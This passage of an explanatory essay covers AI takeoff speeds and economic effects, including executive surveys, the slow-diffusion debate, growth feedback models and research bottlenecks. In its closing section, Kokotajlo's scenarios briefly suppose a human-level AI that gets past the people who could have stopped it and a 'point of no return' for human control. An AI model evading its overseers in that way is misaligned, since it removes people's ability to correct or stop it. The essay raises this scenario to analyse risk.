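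Better algorithms usually improve broad capabilities too, but how fast these grow depends on how much of each gain carries over. In this invented example, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 20% less time than the one before but adds only half as much broad capability:

| Doubling | Months it takes | Broad capability gained | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 4 units | 0.40 |
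| 2nd | 8 | 2 units | 0.25 |
| 3rd | 6.4 | 1 unit | 0.16 |

Algorithmic progress accelerates here, while broad progress slows by more than half. If each doubling added only 10% less than the one before, broad progress would also accelerate, from 0.40 to 0.51 units a month. One reason the carry-over might shrink is that there is little data on work outside software, such as how experienced people handle a difficult negotiation.

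Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They imagine AI solving old puzzles in mathematics and making breakthroughs in computational chemistry while messier fields advance slowly. But they call their sharp division between narrow and broad acceleration a strong simplification, because narrow progress could spill over into other fields. For example, AI aimed only at raising benchmark scores might discover how to make models learn from very few examples while they work, which would help in almost every job.

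### What firms report

Most executives say AI has changed little at their firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% of executives reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported none on employment. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

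The effects are probably small partly because firms use AI lightly. More than two thirds of the executives used it themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and also found adoption "widespread but shallow", with most firms mainly buying subscriptions. They think the benefits are slow to appear in productivity figures because revenue arrives late, as happened with earlier general-purpose technologies.

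Trials with individual workers have found large gains on some tasks, but these shrink when averaged over the economy. The total gain is roughly the saving on a task multiplied by that task's share of the economy, a standard result called Hulten's theorem. If AI cuts the cost of some tasks by 30% and they make up 2% of the economy, the total gain is 0.6%. Yotzov and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who used this theorem to estimate that AI will raise American productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. They also cite a forecast by Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of 1.5 percentage points a year, which compounds to about 16% over ten years. The two forecasts use different measures of productivity, but that alone can't explain the gap.

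The survey is good evidence that AI had little effect on most firms up to 2025, but it doesn't show that AI was improving slowly. In roughly the same three years, METR's time horizon for the best models rose from a few minutes to about five hours, so firms' productivity was a poor measure of AI progress.

The measure of productivity may also miss some benefits. Yotzov and colleagues used sales per employee, which need not rise if a firm uses AI to improve a service without charging more. GDP similarly misses some of the benefits of cheap or free products. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the benefit consumers get from AI chatbots substantially exceeds what the companies earn.

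A small effect today can also grow quickly. AI companies' revenue has been tripling about every year, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Suppose AI adds 0.1% to world output and this contribution triples every year. It would raise economic growth by only 0.2 percentage points in the first year and 0.6 in the second, which would be easy to overlook, but by 15 points in the fifth. The tripling might not last five years, but no one could rule that out from the first two years of data.

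The executives' forecasts deserve similar caution. Yotzov and colleagues asked executives because they know their own firms well, but they may not know what AI will be able to do in 2028. The survey also leaves out firms that don't exist yet, some of which may organise their work around AI from the start.

### The case for slow diffusion

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will spread slowly even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, not that its effects will be small.

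Narayanan's slide deck *AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from invention to impact into four stages, with an example of each. First, researchers develop a method, such as language models. Companies then turn it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Early adopters learn to use the product, perhaps to make simple apps. Finally, organisations and laws adapt, and software might become extremely personalised.

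Each stage can only happen so fast, and better AI does not automatically remove that limit. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that hardly anyone used ChatGPT's reasoning models for nearly a year after their release, until GPT-5 began selecting them automatically. The last stage can take much longer because many people have to agree on a change. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

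Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice.

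*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, replies that these examples come from the most cautious institutions, whereas the most aggressive adopters will determine the pace. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but in one study 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. People can consult a chatbot much as they would a colleague, without waiting for their employer to install anything.

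This shows that AI use can spread quickly, but frequent use need not have large effects. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The executives' answers a year later fit this pattern. The evidence so far on ordinary firms favours Narayanan and Kapoor.

The AI Futures Project has a stronger reply, which is that a few adopters matter far more than the rest. In its scenario, these are the AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use AI and already give their staff the latest models, so AI research could accelerate while most hospitals were still writing their AI policies. This reply concerns the pace of research and the balance of power, and leaves open how soon the wider economy would change.

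*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that even if AI's effects arrive gradually, this would not show that AI belongs in the same category as past technologies, because a slow transformation could still be unlike any earlier one.

The two camps later found they agreed on more than they had expected. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, both think AI will broadly behave like a normal technology until it can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top human experts. Both also think such AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived and companies deployed it within the next decade. When earlier technologies automated a task, people moved to other tasks. AI this capable could do those tasks too, and could presumably do much of the reorganising that makes adoption slow.

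The remaining dispute is mainly about how developers could create such AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would have to learn through long experience in the real world, which would limit the pace of its development. The *AI 2027* group thinks companies could develop it internally by automating AI research. Adoption data can't settle this, because all of it comes from weaker AI. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

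### When output pays for more compute

Economic growth can also speed up AI progress. If better AI raises output, companies can spend part of the extra money on chips and data, which they can use to build still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that this feedback adds to the feedback from better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if

algorithm loop + training compute and data loop + research compute loop > 1

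The first term is the strength of the software feedback alone. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a gain of 9% per index point. The term would reach 1 at a gain of 15%, so their estimate puts it at about 0.6. The two economic loops would have to supply the other 0.4. Nobody knows whether they do, because there is little direct evidence of how strongly output responds to AI capability.

These loops can run before GDP rises. Output in the model can also mean the revenue of one AI company, which buys more chips as its sales grow. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening, although AI companies still get most of their money from investors. Investors can therefore fund faster AI progress, based on what they expect from it, years before the economy shows any benefit. But the loop is fragile, because investors can change their minds and local opposition can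 stop construction. Cunningham and colleagues report that opponents in the United States helped stop at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) combines the economic loop with a technological one, in which advances in one field of research help others. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors made growth accelerate until it became infinite within six years. Real growth can't become infinite, so the result means only that nothing in the model stops the acceleration. Bottlenecks did not change the result as long as AI took over new tasks quickly enough.

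So a software feedback loop too weak to sustain itself could still contribute to explosive economic growth, but this assumes that AI spreads beyond software. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a shorter account of the work, the same economists say that abundant machine intelligence may greatly boost the economy if companies deploy it throughout. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will spread this widely, at least within a few years.

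Trammell and Korinek reviewed economic models and found that growth would rise dramatically under a wide range of assumptions if machines could do all the work of production, including making more machines. They found that automating research would speed up this transformation but might not be enough to cause it. Anyone who argues that automated AI research would lead to explosive economic growth therefore also has to explain how AI would take over physical production.

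### What happens after AI research is automated?

Cotra suggests measuring takeoff by the speed of progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and robotics. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, she supposes that AI can do all the intellectual work in these fields by 2028, and asks how many years of progress, at the pace of the last two decades, the fields would then make in each calendar year.

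On the fast view, AI improves itself through software alone and becomes vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology hardly changes. The AI then needs only months, weeks or even days to develop technologies that would have taken people centuries.

On the slow view, self-improvement also accelerates, but only once AI and robots have automated the physical work behind AI, such as making chips. Progress is broader and more gradual, and physical technology visibly speeds up before AI can do all of a scientist's intellectual work. The world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI hold a third view, in which automating science speeds up research modestly or keeps it from slowing down.

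These views differ mainly on how far intelligence can replace experiments. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. Suppose developing a battery material takes ten months, four for planning and analysis and six for making and testing samples. If AI did the planning and analysis instantly, each project would still take six months, so research would be only about 1.7 times as fast. With the same help, a software project that needs nine months of thinking and one of testing would be ten times as fast.

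In the battery example, progress would be much faster only if AI needed fewer or shorter tests. The AI Futures Project expects this because nothing suggests that today's AI learns from data as efficiently as possible. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, even though teenagers learn to drive in a few months. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the delay to safety, since developers could put more cars on the road only as the technology improved. They expect similar limits wherever AI has to learn from experiments on people, as in drug testing.

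Better learning reduces the number of tests but doesn't shorten a year-long drug trial, so both sides have a point. Progress would probably be very uneven across the sciences, at least at first. The fast view requires AI to overcome nearly all such delays, and there is little evidence yet that it could.

How much AI speeds up physical research matters for the balance of power. If AI can compress centuries of research into weeks, a country with a six-month lead in AI could gain a lead of centuries in weapons. If physical research becomes only a few times faster, the same lead would amount to at most a few years of ordinary progress.

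### Could the danger come before the growth?

Christiano defines slow takeoff by how quickly world output doubles. Daniel Kokotajlo objected to such measures in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He thinks the date that matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. This could come years before or after output accelerates.

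Kokotajlo reasons that AI capabilities would cause both faster economic growth and a decisive shift in political influence, but the two might depend on different capabilities and follow after different delays. AI may have to be cheaper than human workers before it speeds up the whole economy, and companies may have to build factories and displace established competitors. A single AI that costs a million dollars a day to run might be enough to gain decisive political influence. Governments might also keep their best AI secret in a new cold war, where it could change the balance of power without adding much to output.

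Kokotajlo gives European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. But world output was still on its old trend, and its growth did not really pick up until around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this analogy, which Christiano disputed.

GDP can also give a misleading picture of takeoff speed. Christiano's definition counts a takeoff as slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, profitable AI products and small accidents alarm people for years, but the products spread so slowly that economic growth later jumps from 3% a year to 300%. This would count as fast, although people had plenty of warning. In another scenario, a government project suddenly produces human-level AI that costs $10,000 an hour. The AI soon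 gets past the people who could have stopped it, but the takeoff counts as slow because the AI is too expensive to transform the economy at once, and output doubles over four years first.

These scenarios show only that danger can rise without a matching rise in output. Kokotajlo wrote that his arguments were not conclusive, though he later added that he expected the point of no return to come first. But they do show that steady GDP figures are not good evidence of safety. He proposed looking instead at the period before the point of no return. Takeoff would be slower, in the sense he cares about, if during that period people had smaller failures to learn from, took the risks seriously, and had many different AI systems from many developers.

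Christiano told Kokotajlo that he still expected output to accelerate first. He thinks AI products will take much less time to develop than earlier products, so companies could deploy and benefit from each generation months or years before a substantially better one arrived. The surveys of executives offer little support for this so far, since many firms adopted AI quickly but few had seen much benefit. Researchers could test his claim more directly by measuring the delay between a model's release and productivity gains at the firms that use it, and checking whether that delay is getting shorter.
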